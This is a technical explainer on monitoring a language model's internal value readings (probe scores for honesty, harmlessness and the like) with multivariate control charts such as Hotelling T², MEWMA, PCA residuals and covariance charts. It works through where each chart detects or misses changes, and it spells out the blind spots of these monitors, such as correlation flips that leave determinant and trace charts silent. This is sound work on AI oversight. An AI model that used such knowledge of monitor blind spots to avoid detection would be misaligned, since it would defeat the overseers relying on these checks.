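# Monitoring joint shifts across many value representations with multivariate control charts

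## Value readings, their normal ranges and what a joint shift is

A multivariate control chart is a graph with alarm limits that tracks several measurements of one process. Factories use these charts to detect changes in a production line. They might also help to monitor large language models, because researchers can compute, from a model's internal activity, numbers that indicate how strongly it represents a value such as honesty. Suppose an operator records one number for honesty and one for harmlessness in every conversation. For months the two rise and fall together. After an update they no longer do, and some conversations show high honesty and low harmlessness, a combination that was rare before. Each number stays inside its usual range, so an alarm set on either one alone doesn't go off.

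### From activations to readings

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called the activation, written h. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, h has 4,096 coordinates. A linear probe turns this list into one number, the score, by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding the products and an offset: s = w·h + b. The weight vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and apart from the offset and the length of w, the score measures how far h extends along that direction. The probe therefore misses many changes in h, because movement at right angles to w does not change the score (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

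The usual way to find a direction is to contrast examples. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this for seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations for each set of prompts, taken at the last token of the input. The direction is the mean activation for the prompts that embody the trait minus the mean for those that contradict it, rescaled to length one. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the same subtraction to activations from the model's responses, comparing responses that show a trait with those that do not.

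Other researchers fit the weights to labelled text. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained one probe with ten outputs, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They standardised each output by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean for every value.

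Each of those ten numbers is a value reading, the number a probe returns for one value on one input. The ten readings from the same input form a reading vector of length p = 10. Probes vary in how accurately their readings track the value named in the label, and the label can overstate what a probe measures. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises a test. It reports that directions built from different framings of that concept aligned far less than two directions built from separate halves of the items under one framing. An "honesty reading" is a reading on one particular contrast, and a monitor has to keep that contrast fixed.

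### Three things called "related"

Two readings on the same input come from the same activation, so the way they vary together follows from the way activations vary. Write Σ_h for the covariance matrix of the activations, the table that holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The offsets drop out, and the covariance of readings i and j is

`Cov(s_i, s_j) = w_i' Σ_h w_j`

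where the prime turns a column of weights into a row. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. With ten readings there are ten variances and 45 covariances, and ten separate charts, one per reading, leave all 45 covariances unmonitored.

The angle between w_i and w_j does not depend on Σ_h, so it does not determine the correlation between the two readings. Suppose there are two uncorrelated activation coordinates, and the directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular. If the coordinates have variances 9 and 1, each reading has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. If both coordinates have variance 5, the correlation is zero, and if the variances are 1 and 9, it is −0.8. The directions are the same in all three cases, and each reading's variance is always 5.

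Papers on model internals still often report angles, as cosines (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions), and draw conclusions about independence from them. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six probes in each of five models. The largest absolute cosine was 0.25, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the six dimensions are structurally independent. By the formula above, small cosines do not make the readings uncorrelated. The cosines also depend on how one builds the directions. In the raw mean differences for the same six dimensions, a single shared component explained 68 to 97 percent of the variance. Rescaling the activation coordinates, and the weights to match, also changes the angles but not the readings, which is why Tsatsos puts two models' activations on one scale before comparing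 their directions.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured both quantities for affective states rather than values. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and ran them over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. Cosines between the probe directions ranged from −0.45 to 0.54. They took readings at the point where the model begins to answer a question about its state, and correlations between these readings ranged from −0.85 to 0.79.

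The sign of a correlation between readings may not carry over to what the model says. In the same conversations, the models also rated their own states from 0 to 9, and ratings of different states correlated positively, at 0.23 on average. The probe readings over the responses just before those questions correlated at −0.10.

Training experiments give similar evidence. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned copies of a model (trained them further on a small dataset), each towards one of 24 traits, and measured how the average activation on 50 neutral prompts changed. All 276 pairwise cosines between these changes were positive, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. Much of this similarity comes from a component common to all the fine-tuning runs, but even with that component removed, the behavioural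 opposites were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether the cosine between two value vectors predicts how training on one value changes behaviour on the other. The best activation-based vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with a maximum of 0.89 for any symmetric measure.

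*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a counter-case. It compared the relationships between questionnaire scales predicted from activations with those in the model's actual answers. The two sets of relationships correlated at 0.94 in one model and 0.84 in another, although the paper notes that this does not show the measured directions cause the answers. The activations came from the last token before the model answered each item, which probably favours a close match. A probe that measures "honesty" in general conversation lacks this advantage, and if its readings stop correlating with other readings, that is, for now, evidence only about representations.

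### The control chart for one reading

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart in 1924. It plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the normal mean and a control limit on either side, by convention three standard deviations away. The range between the limits is called the band, and a point outside it raises an alarm.

Analysts use a control chart in two phases. In Phase I, the baseline period, they collect data from a time when the process ran normally, discard points caused by a known fault, and estimate the mean, the standard deviation and the limits. In Phase II, the monitoring period, they compare each new point with those limits. The band between the limits describes what the process usually does, which may differ from what people want it to do. If a model was already misleading users throughout Phase I, the same behavior in Phase II will produce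 an honesty reading inside the band.

Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the mean number of plotted points before an alarm. For independent, normally distributed readings, 0.27 percent of points fall outside the three-standard-deviation band by chance, so an unchanged process produces a false alarm about once in 370 points. After a change, the run length should be short. If the mean moves by two standard deviations, the alarm comes after about six points on average, and if it moves by one, after about 44. Using more charts makes false alarms more frequent. Ten independent readings with a chart each would give one about every 37 points. To restore the old rate, an operator has to widen every band, which slows detection.

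### Joint shifts, in means and in covariance

A joint shift is a change in the distribution of the reading vector in which every reading stays within its own band. For example, if standardised honesty and harmlessness readings have a baseline correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.63, because the two usually move together. A conversation that scores +2 on honesty and −2 on harmlessness is within both bands, but the difference of 4 is more than six standard deviations from the mean difference.

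A joint shift can be a change in means. For example, average honesty could rise by one standard deviation and average harmlessness fall by one, with their correlation unchanged. Each separate chart would take about 44 points to signal the change, while a chart of honesty minus harmlessness would take fewer than two.

In a covariance shift, the relationships between readings change, whether or not the means do. If the correlation between two readings falls from 0.8 to zero and nothing else changes, each reading's separate chart still alarms once in 370 points. But the difference between the two readings now varies more than twice as widely and falls outside its old band about every sixth point.

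This works because someone knew to plot honesty minus harmlessness. Ten readings have 45 pairwise differences and infinitely many weighted combinations, and nobody knows beforehand which one will matter. Multivariate charts address this problem. The best known, Hotelling's T², measures how far a set of readings is from the baseline mean, taking the baseline covariance into account.

### What counts as one observation

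These figures mean little until one decides what a single point on the chart represents. That choice also determines which covariance the chart is about.

| Unit | One point on the chart | What covariance between points describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Readings at one token | How readings move together within a text |
| Conversation | Readings at a fixed position, or an average over the text | How readings move together from one conversation to the next |
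| Batch | The mean, or the covariance matrix, of many conversations | How these summaries move together from batch to batch |
| Training checkpoint | Mean readings of one saved version of the model | How average readings move together over training |

Tokens are plentiful, but neighbouring ones share most of their context, so their readings are far from independent. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained ten value probes on labels for individual tokens, then averaged the token scores into one number per text. Liscio and colleagues take one reading vector per turn of a conversation, at the final token. Turns are not independent either. Martorell and Bianchi found a median correlation of 0.50 between readings at the start of consecutive assistant messages. A baseline from one position is also not reliable for another, because correlations between probes vary with position.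 The average correlation between different probes was −0.10 when Martorell and Bianchi averaged over a response, and indistinguishable from zero at the single token after a rating question.

Batches make small shifts in the mean easier to detect. The average reading over 100 independent conversations has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reading, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the individual readings is a shift of three standard deviations in the average. A batch also provides an estimate of its own covariance matrix, which a single reading vector cannot provide.

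Averaging over prompts can hide changes in how value readings vary together. Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts through each saved checkpoint of a model, average the activations and project the average onto their seven directions. If the honesty and harmlessness readings stopped rising and falling together across prompts but their averages stayed the same, the seven projected values would not change. Keeping the 115 separate reading vectors would preserve the information about how the readings vary together.

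### A changed model or changed inputs

Σ_h depends on both the model's weights and the texts it processes, so an alarm alone does not show which of them changed. When Martorell and Bianchi replaced the next user message with a rating question, the readings moved by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, about the distance from the centre line to a control limit, even though the model's weights had not changed. A question about the length of the previous response moved them just as far. In live use, a new mix of prompts can also alter correlations without any change to the model.

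The cleanest remedy is to give every version of the model the same prompts, as in the checkpoint experiment, so that any systematic difference in the readings comes from the weights. An operator could chart readings from a fixed panel of prompts alongside those from live traffic. If only the live chart alarms, the inputs have probably changed, though the model may instead have changed in a way that the panel's prompts don't reveal.

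A model can also change without its values changing. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscores a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This result is more reassuring for classification than for control charts, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Control limits depend on the scores' level and spread, which can both change while the order stays the same. An operator who replaces the model would therefore be wise to repeat Phase I.

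Further training also has side effects. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on data designed to encourage no particular trait, then scored the models' answers for all 24 traits. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the scores shifted about half as much as a trait's score typically does when training targets a different trait. Some movement after an update is therefore expected, and a comparison run on neutral data gives an idea of how much.

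## What mathematics says about T², moving averages and residuals

*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) traces multivariate process control to a 1947 paper in which the statistician Harold Hotelling applied it to bombsights. Hotelling's statistic, T², is still the basis of the most commonly used multivariate chart, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025). T² scales departures from the baseline by the baseline covariance, so a departure in a direction where the readings vary little gives a larger T² than an equal departure in a direction where they vary a lot.

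### From two bands to an ellipse

For a single reading x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is (x − μ)²/σ², and the usual three-standard-deviation alarm goes off when this exceeds 9. For several uncorrelated readings, one can add up the squared distances. If the readings are correlated, the sum would count their shared movement more than once, so one first has to replace them with uncorrelated combinations.

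Take the standardised honesty and harmlessness readings from before, x₁ and x₂, with a baseline correlation of 0.8. Their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. Dividing each square by its variance gives

`T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.6 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.4`

The general formula, for any number of readings, is

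`T² = (x − μ)'Σ⁻¹(x − μ)`

where x is now the whole reading vector, μ the vector of baseline means and Σ the baseline covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ plays the part that division by σ² plays for one reading. The square root of T² is the Mahalanobis distance.

If the readings are normally distributed and μ and Σ are known, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of p squared independent standard normal variables. For two readings, the probability that T² exceeds a limit L is e^(−L/2). A false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent, the same as for a single chart, therefore requires a limit of −2 ln 0.0027 = 11.83. (When an operator has to estimate μ and Σ, the limit comes from an F distribution and is somewhat higher.)

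The points with T² = 11.83 form an ellipse, stretched along the line on which the two readings are equal. The point (2, 2) has a sum of 4 and a difference of 0, so its T² is 16/3.6 = 4.4, which puts it well inside the ellipse. The point (2, −2) has a sum of 0 and a difference of 4, so its T² is 16/0.4 = 40. Even (1.1, −1.1) lies outside the ellipse. The separate charts give the same result for (2, 2) and (2, −2). The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* illustrates the same effect with two negatively correlated measurements.

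The ellipse also extends beyond the bands at its two ends. At (3.2, 3.2) both separate charts raise an alarm, but T² is only 11.4, so the T² chart does not. A T² chart therefore can't fully replace the separate charts.

### When only the correlation changes

One odd conversation is not yet a covariance shift. After such a shift, all the points come from a new distribution, and the question is how often they fall outside the old ellipse. Write Σ₀ for the baseline covariance matrix, Σ₁ for the new one and δ for any change in the means. Then

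`mean T² = tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁) + δ'Σ₀⁻¹δ`

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To derive this, note that T² is a single number and so equals its own trace. The trace of a product stays the same when one moves the first factor to the end, so T² equals the trace of Σ₀⁻¹ times (x − μ)(x − μ)'. The mean of that last matrix is Σ₁ + δδ', which gives the two terms. With no change at all, the trace is p, here 2.

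Now let the correlation change from 0.8 to some new value r and leave everything else as it was. The variance of the sum becomes 2 + 2r and that of the difference becomes 2 − 2r, so

`mean T² = (2 + 2r)/3.6 + (2 − 2r)/0.4`

For r = 0 this is 0.56 + 5 = 5.6. The same two terms determine the alarm rate, because T² is now 0.56 times one squared standard normal variable plus 5 times another. The larger term alone exceeds the alarm limit of 11.83 when its normal variable is more than 1.54 from zero, which happens 12.4 percent of the time. The smaller term adds about one percentage point to the alarm rate. If the correlation flips to −0.8, the factor 5 becomes 9, the 1.54 cutoff falls to 1.15 and the alarm rate is about 25 percent.

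| Correlation after the change | Mean T² | Points above the limit of 11.83 | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no change) | 2.0 | 0.27% | 370 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 2% | 46 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 13% | 7 |
| −0.8 | 9.1 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.1% | 900 |

T² quickly detects the joint shift when a strong correlation disappears or reverses, while the separate charts stay at 370 in every row.

In the last row, by contrast, the correlation rises to 0.95 and the chart alarms less often than before the change, because the difference between the readings shrinks and most points move closer to the centre of the ellipse. An operator who sees fewer alarms than usual would probably conclude that nothing is wrong. For value readings this could be a serious mistake, since honesty and harmlessness readings that have become nearly identical may mean that the model no longer distinguishes the two.

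T² charts usually have only an upper limit. This makes sense for monitoring means because, as Bersimis and colleagues explain, a small value corresponds to a point close to the target. Adding a lower limit would do little to help detect a tighter correlation. If an operator set one so that 0.27 percent of baseline points fell below it, tightening the correlation to 0.95 would raise that share only to about 0.5 percent. A single point near the centre is weak evidence that the whole cloud of points has narrowed. Detecting that change requires estimating the spread from many reading vectors at once, as covariance charts do.

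### How far the result carries over

The detection speed in the table depends on the high baseline correlation. T² detects a covariance shift to the extent that the shift adds variance in a direction where the baseline had little, and with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two readings has only a ninth of the variance of their sum. If the baseline correlation is 0.3 and it disappears, the mean of T² rises only from 2 to 2.2 and the alarm rate from 0.27 to about 0.6 percent, or once in roughly 160 points. A correlation of 0.8 is near the strongest that Martorell and Bianchi found among affective-state readings, so T² will be slower to detect a lost correlation in many pairs of readings.

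More readings also dilute the signal. Suppose the honesty and harmlessness pair is part of a vector of ten, and the other eight readings are unrelated and unchanged. The limit for ten readings is 26.9. If the pair's correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, the alarm rate is about 6 percent, half the rate for the pair alone, because the limit has to be high enough to allow for ordinary variation in the other eight.

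Two changes in correlation can also offset each other. For example, four readings might form two unrelated pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8. If one correlation falls to 0.7 and the other rises to 0.9, the mean of T² stays at exactly 4, so even a long-run average of T² would not reveal either change. The pair with the weaker correlation produces more extreme values, which raises the alarm rate, but only to about 0.45 percent.

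An alarm also does not show what kind of change caused it. Ebadi, Chenouri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* that Hotelling-type charts confound shifts in the mean with shifts in scale. Suppose both readings keep their correlation of 0.8 but their variances grow by a factor of 2.8. The mean of T² is then 5.6 and the alarm rate is 12 percent, both almost the same as when the correlation vanishes. The separate charts would help to distinguish the growth in variance from the loss of correlation, because each would alarm at about 7 percent of points when the variances grow.

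### Shifts in the means, along and against the correlation

T² was designed for means, and *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) still describes it as a method for monitoring the mean vector. When the covariance Σ stays the same, the chart's average run length depends on the mean shift δ only through the squared distance δ'Σ⁻¹δ, called the noncentrality parameter. Two shifts of the same size in standard deviations can differ greatly in this distance.

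If both average readings rise by half a standard deviation, the shift runs along the correlation and its squared distance is 1²/3.6 = 0.28. If honesty instead rises by half a standard deviation and harmlessness falls by half, the shift runs against the correlation and its squared distance is 1²/0.4 = 2.5, nine times as large. A T² chart takes about 190 points on average to signal the first shift and about 20 to signal the second. A chart of honesty alone, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 155 for either. So for means too, T² beats separate charts when readings that normally move together move apart, but not when they move together.

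Even 20 points is slow for detecting a lasting change, because each T² value uses only the current reading vector. The simplest remedy is to average over a window of recent reading vectors, as with batches, which lowers the control limit while a lasting shift keeps its full size. Zhao, He and colleagues (2020) worked out how long the window must be in *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults*. They call a fault guaranteed detectable if it raises an alarm whenever the normal part of the average stays within its own limit. This requires the shift's distance to be more than twice the square root of the window's control limit. With a very large baseline sample, the window must therefore be at least 19 points long for the shift against the correlation and 171 for the shift along it.

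A longer window isn't always better. Zhao and colleagues studied faults that come and go, and when a window is longer than the fault, normal points dilute the average. The control limit also can't shrink to zero with a finite baseline, because the baseline mean contains error that later averaging can't remove.

### MEWMA and multivariate CUSUM

A moving average drops old points abruptly. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, introduced a chart, MEWMA for short, in which they fade gradually. After each new reading vector x_t, the operator updates a running average z_t:

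`z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)`

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the running average z_t is just the latest reading vector, and the chart is the same as a T² chart. Smaller weights make the average depend more on earlier readings. The operator computes T² for z_t using the covariance matrix of z_t, which approaches λ/(2 − λ) times Σ as t grows.

At λ = 0.1 this factor is 1/19, so once the running average has caught up with a lasting shift, the shift's squared distance is 19 times larger than in a single reading vector. For the shift against the correlation, it rises from 2.5 to 47.5. Knoth (2018), *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, gives a limit of 8.63 for two readings at this weight, for one false alarm in 200 points. Leaving random variation aside, the average closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its new mean at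 each step, so this shift crosses the limit at the sixth point. The shift along the correlation reaches only 0.28 × 19 = 5.3, so it crosses the limit only if random variation adds to it or λ is smaller.

The gain is largest for small shifts. Choi, Lee and Hawkins (2002), in *A General Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, simulated a MEWMA chart with λ = 0.1 on four measurements, set to give one false alarm in 300 points. It signalled a shift at a Mahalanobis distance of 0.4 after about 60 points. A T² chart with the same false-alarm rate would take about 230.

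The best λ depends on the shift one wants to detect. *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence* (Wu and Wu, 2022) derives an approximation for charts with rare false alarms. In this approximation, the best λ is proportional to the squared distance of the shift, and the resulting detection delay is inversely proportional to that squared distance. With one false alarm per 370 points, the formulas give roughly λ = 0.22 and a delay of 6 points for the shift against the correlation, and λ = 0.024 and a delay of 52 points for the shift along it. Smoothing speeds up both detections, but the shift along the correlation still takes about nine times as long to detect, the same ratio as before.

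Wu and Wu also simulated ten data streams correlated through a common source of variation and ran a MEWMA chart that treated them as independent. False alarms became far more frequent as the common source grew. A chart with the correct covariance kept its false-alarm rate, but it took longer to detect shifts as the correlation increased.

The other family of charts with memory is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the mean instead of averaging them. If the direction of the shift is known, the operator only needs to track one number. In the version that Bersimis and colleagues attribute to Healy, the operator combines each vector of readings into one weighted sum, subtracts half the distance of the expected shift, adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. For the shift against the correlation, the weighted sum is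 honesty minus harmlessness, in units of that difference's standard deviation.

If the direction is unknown, a chart can accumulate the whole vector of deviations, shrink it slightly towards zero at each step, and raise an alarm when its Mahalanobis length exceeds a limit. Crosier proposed a chart of this kind, and Pignatiello and Runger proposed a similar one. Both also tried applying an ordinary CUSUM to successive T² values, or their square roots, and found that it performs poorly for mean shifts. Squaring discards the direction of each deviation, so ten small deviations in the same direction look the same as ten in random directions. Lowry and colleagues found that MEWMA performs about as well as the multivariate CUSUM charts.

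All these charts have a weakness known as inertia. If the running average has drifted one way when a shift occurs in the opposite direction, it must first move back, which delays the alarm. Published run lengths often leave out this delay because they assume that the shift begins while the average is exactly at the baseline mean. Knoth warns that this assumption can be substantially misleading. Lowry and colleagues advise always running a plain T² chart as well. That chart has no memory, so it responds to a large shift immediately.

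### Averaging does not help with correlations

Memory does not speed up the detection of covariance shifts. When the means are unchanged, averaging shrinks the new covariance by exactly the same factor as the old one, so the factor cancels in T² and the mean of the statistic is tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁) whatever the window or weight. If a correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, that mean is 5.6 for single conversations, for averages of 100 conversations and for a MEWMA chart once it has settled.

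Averaging over batches delays the detection of a vanished correlation. Suppose an operator computes T² from the average of each batch of 100 independent conversations. If the means shift, the squared distance grows a hundredfold, to 28 along the correlation and 250 against it, and the first batch will almost certainly raise an alarm. If the correlation vanishes, the alarm rate is still 13 percent, but per batch instead of per conversation. The alarm then comes after about 750 conversations, whereas a T² chart of single conversations would need seven or eight. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of change therefore has to keep the individual reading vectors.

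### Principal components and the residual

With many readings, some will be almost redundant, for instance because two probes have nearly the same direction. The baseline covariance matrix is then nearly singular, which makes T² unstable. The common remedy is principal component analysis, which replaces the p readings with p uncorrelated combinations, ordered by baseline variance. The analyst keeps the first k, which explain most of the variance, and treats the rest as a residual.

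Write z_i for the value of component i (not to be confused with the running average above) and l_i for its baseline variance. The chart then splits in two:

`T² on the retained components = z₁²/l₁ + … + z_k²/l_k`

`SPE = z_(k+1)² + … + z_p²`

Squared prediction error (SPE), which many papers call Q, is the squared distance between the reading vector and its reconstruction from the retained components. Bersimis and colleagues give an approximate limit for SPE based on the variances of the discarded components and the squares and cubes of those variances.

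In the two-reading example, the components are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2. Their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so the sum explains 90 percent of the total variance. If one keeps only the sum, the SPE is half the squared difference between the readings. Its mean is 0.2, and its limit is 1.8 at a false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent. The SPE is 0 at the point (2, 2) and 8 at (2, −2).

When the correlation flips to −0.8, the variance of the residual rises ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.8, which raises the mean SPE to the old limit. About 32 percent of points now exceed that limit, compared with 25 percent for T² on both readings. If the correlation falls to 0, the figures are 18 percent for SPE and 13 percent for T². SPE does better because it measures only the component whose variance grew. T² on the retained component almost never signals after the flip, because the variance of the sum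 has fallen to a ninth of what it was. SPE and T² on the retained component still rarely detect a stronger correlation. At 0.95, the residual has a quarter of its old variance and SPE practically never signals, while the alarm rate on the retained component rises only to 0.4 percent.

SPE can rise when only the means have shifted, and it can stay the same when the covariance has changed. If average honesty rises by one standard deviation and average harmlessness falls by one, with the covariance unchanged, the mean SPE goes from 0.2 to 2.2, which is higher than after the flip. A covariance shift that affects only the retained components leaves the distribution of SPE exactly as it was. SPE is therefore an unreliable guide to what changed in the process, although it is commonly read as one. For example, *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (Nguyen Duy, Gabauer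 and Nikzad-Langerodi, 2022) states that a high SPE indicates a change in covariance structure, whereas a high T² indicates a sample that fits the model but is unusual within it. This is a reasonable description of a single point, since a point with a high SPE does break the baseline pattern.

The number of components kept also matters a lot. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) monitored 18 sensors on a light aircraft and kept the 14 components needed to explain 98 percent of the variance. In the two-reading example, the same rule would keep both components, leaving no residual to monitor.

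SPE has another drawback when several components are discarded. It adds up their squares without dividing by their variances, so the components with the largest variances dominate. Suppose three discarded components have variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01, and a change in the relationships between readings multiplies the smallest variance by nine. The mean SPE rises only from 0.81 to 0.89, which is hardly noticeable. In a T² that includes all components, the same change adds 8 to the mean. Bersimis and colleagues describe an alternative by Hawkins that divides each discarded component by its standard deviation before squaring. This restores the sensitivity to tight relationships, but it also brings back the division by very small variances that led people to discard those components.

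## Charts built to watch the covariance matrix, and how they perform in simulation

A T² or SPE chart detects a covariance shift only if some combination of readings starts to vary more. A covariance chart checks for the shift directly, by estimating the covariance matrix of recent reading vectors and comparing it with the baseline. Research on such charts is fairly new. Ajadi, Wang and Zwetsloot (2019), in *A Review of Dispersion Control Charts for Multivariate Individual Observations*, found 30 papers on charts that work from single observations, 21 of them from 2010 or later.

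Ebadi and colleagues give two reasons covariance is harder to monitor than the mean. There is more to estimate, since ten readings have 10 means but 55 variances and covariances. It also isn't clear how to condense those 55 numbers into the one number a chart plots.

It can be unclear whether a covariance matrix has become "larger", because variance can rise for some combinations of readings and fall for others. If the correlation between honesty and harmlessness falls from 0.8 to 0, for example, their difference varies more and their sum varies less. Any change in correlations alone has this kind of mixed effect. Many industrial charts are nevertheless designed to detect only increases in spread, which Ebadi and colleagues describe as usually more important to detect than decreases. Yen and Shiau's chart, for instance, counts only the combinations whose variance has grown. It would detect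 the lost correlation but almost entirely miss a rise from 0.8 to 0.95, which would require the companion chart for decreases.

### Determinant and trace

The most common covariance chart plots |S|, the determinant of a batch's covariance matrix, also called the generalised variance. For two readings, each with variance one, and correlation r between them, the determinant is 1 − r². A simpler chart plots the trace, the sum of the variances.

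At the baseline correlation of 0.8, the determinant is 0.36 and the trace is 2, and neither changes if the correlation flips to −0.8. The determinants and traces computed from batches also keep the same distribution, because data with a correlation of −0.8 are distributed like baseline data with the sign of one reading reversed, and that reversal doesn't change any batch's determinant or trace. Both charts would therefore keep alarming at their normal false-alarm rate indefinitely.

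The trace doesn't include covariances. The determinant does, but it is the product of the variances along the principal components, so growth in one direction can cancel shrinkage in another. In the flip, the variance of the sum falls to a ninth and that of the difference rises ninefold, so the determinant stays the same.

Costa and Machado's VMAX chart plots the largest variance of any single reading in the batch. This is convenient because an alarm shows which reading triggered it, but the chart has no term for covariances either. Adding memory to separate charts doesn't solve this. Ajadi and colleagues cite two papers that found sets of one-variable CUSUM or EWMA charts (EWMA is the one-variable form of MEWMA) ineffective against changes in correlation. The VMIX chart, for two readings, first subtracts from one reading what the other predicts. The average of the squares is then exactly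 half the batch's average T², so VMIX does respond to a lost or reversed correlation.

### Alt's likelihood ratio

In 1985 F. B. Alt proposed a chart that combines the trace and the determinant. It is based on a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the baseline matrix and the batch's own matrix explain the batch. For n reading vectors the statistic is

`R = (n − 1) × [tr(Σ₀⁻¹S) − ln(|S|/|Σ₀|) − p]`

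The expression in brackets can be written as a sum of p terms, one for each of p suitable combinations of readings. If d is a combination's new variance divided by its baseline variance, its term is d − ln d − 1, which is zero when d = 1 and positive otherwise. So a decrease in one combination's variance can no longer cancel an increase in another's.

In the two-reading example, the combinations are the sum and the difference. After the flip, the sum contributes 1.3 (d = 1/9) and the difference 5.8 (d = 9), for a total of 7.1. The table gives the corresponding values for other changes, excluding sampling error.

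| Change from the baseline | Determinant | Trace | Mean T² | Alt's expression in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correlation 0.8) | 0.36 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Correlation 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Correlation −0.8 | 0.36 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Correlation 0.95 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Both variances 2.8 times larger | 2.82 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Alt's expression, R, is the only one in the table that rises for every change. For large batches, R follows a chi-squared distribution with p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed, which gives a limit of about 14.2 for two readings at the usual false-alarm rate. With 100 conversations per batch, a correlation of 0.95 brings R to about 99 × 0.64 = 63, so the first batch after the change will almost certainly raise an alarm. A T² chart of single conversations raises fewer alarms after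 the same change.

The advantage persists with more readings. If the pair is part of a vector of ten, and the other eight readings are unrelated and unchanged, the limit rises to about 89, while R averages about 120. But each batch must contain more vectors than there are readings in a vector, because otherwise the determinant of S is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

### Updating the matrix after every conversation

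Charts for single observations build up their estimate of the covariance matrix gradually. They usually begin by whitening, a linear change of coordinates U = A(x − μ), with A chosen so that the baseline readings become uncorrelated with variance one. The baseline covariance matrix of U is then the identity matrix I. After each conversation, the chart updates a running covariance matrix:

`Z_i = ωU_iU_i' + (1 − ω)Z_(i−1)`

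The weight ω works like λ in a MEWMA chart, but this chart averages squares and products of the readings instead of the reading vectors, which makes a covariance shift easier to detect.

The MEWMS chart (multivariate exponentially weighted mean square), which Huwang, Yeh and Wu introduced in 2007, tracks the trace of Z, its simplest summary. The trace of U_iU_i' is the T² of conversation i, so MEWMS is a running average of T² values. With ω = 0.1 and two readings, this average has a baseline mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If the two readings lose their correlation, the mean rises to 5.6, almost eight standard deviations above the baseline.

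MEWMS has a lower limit, so in principle it can detect readings that have become too similar. But at a correlation of 0.95 the trace settles at 1.3, only 1.5 standard deviations below normal. Reducing ω to 0.02 widens that gap to 3.3 standard deviations, but the chart then needs many more conversations to reflect a change. The upper and lower limits are also equally far from the mean, which fits the statistic poorly because its distribution has a longer upper tail. Ajadi and colleagues cite this as the reason MEWMS detects decreases in variance badly.

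In Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao (2008), *Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Covariance Matrix*, the same running matrix enters Alt's formula. The chart, called MEWMC, plots

`c_i = tr(Z_i) − log|Z_i| − p`

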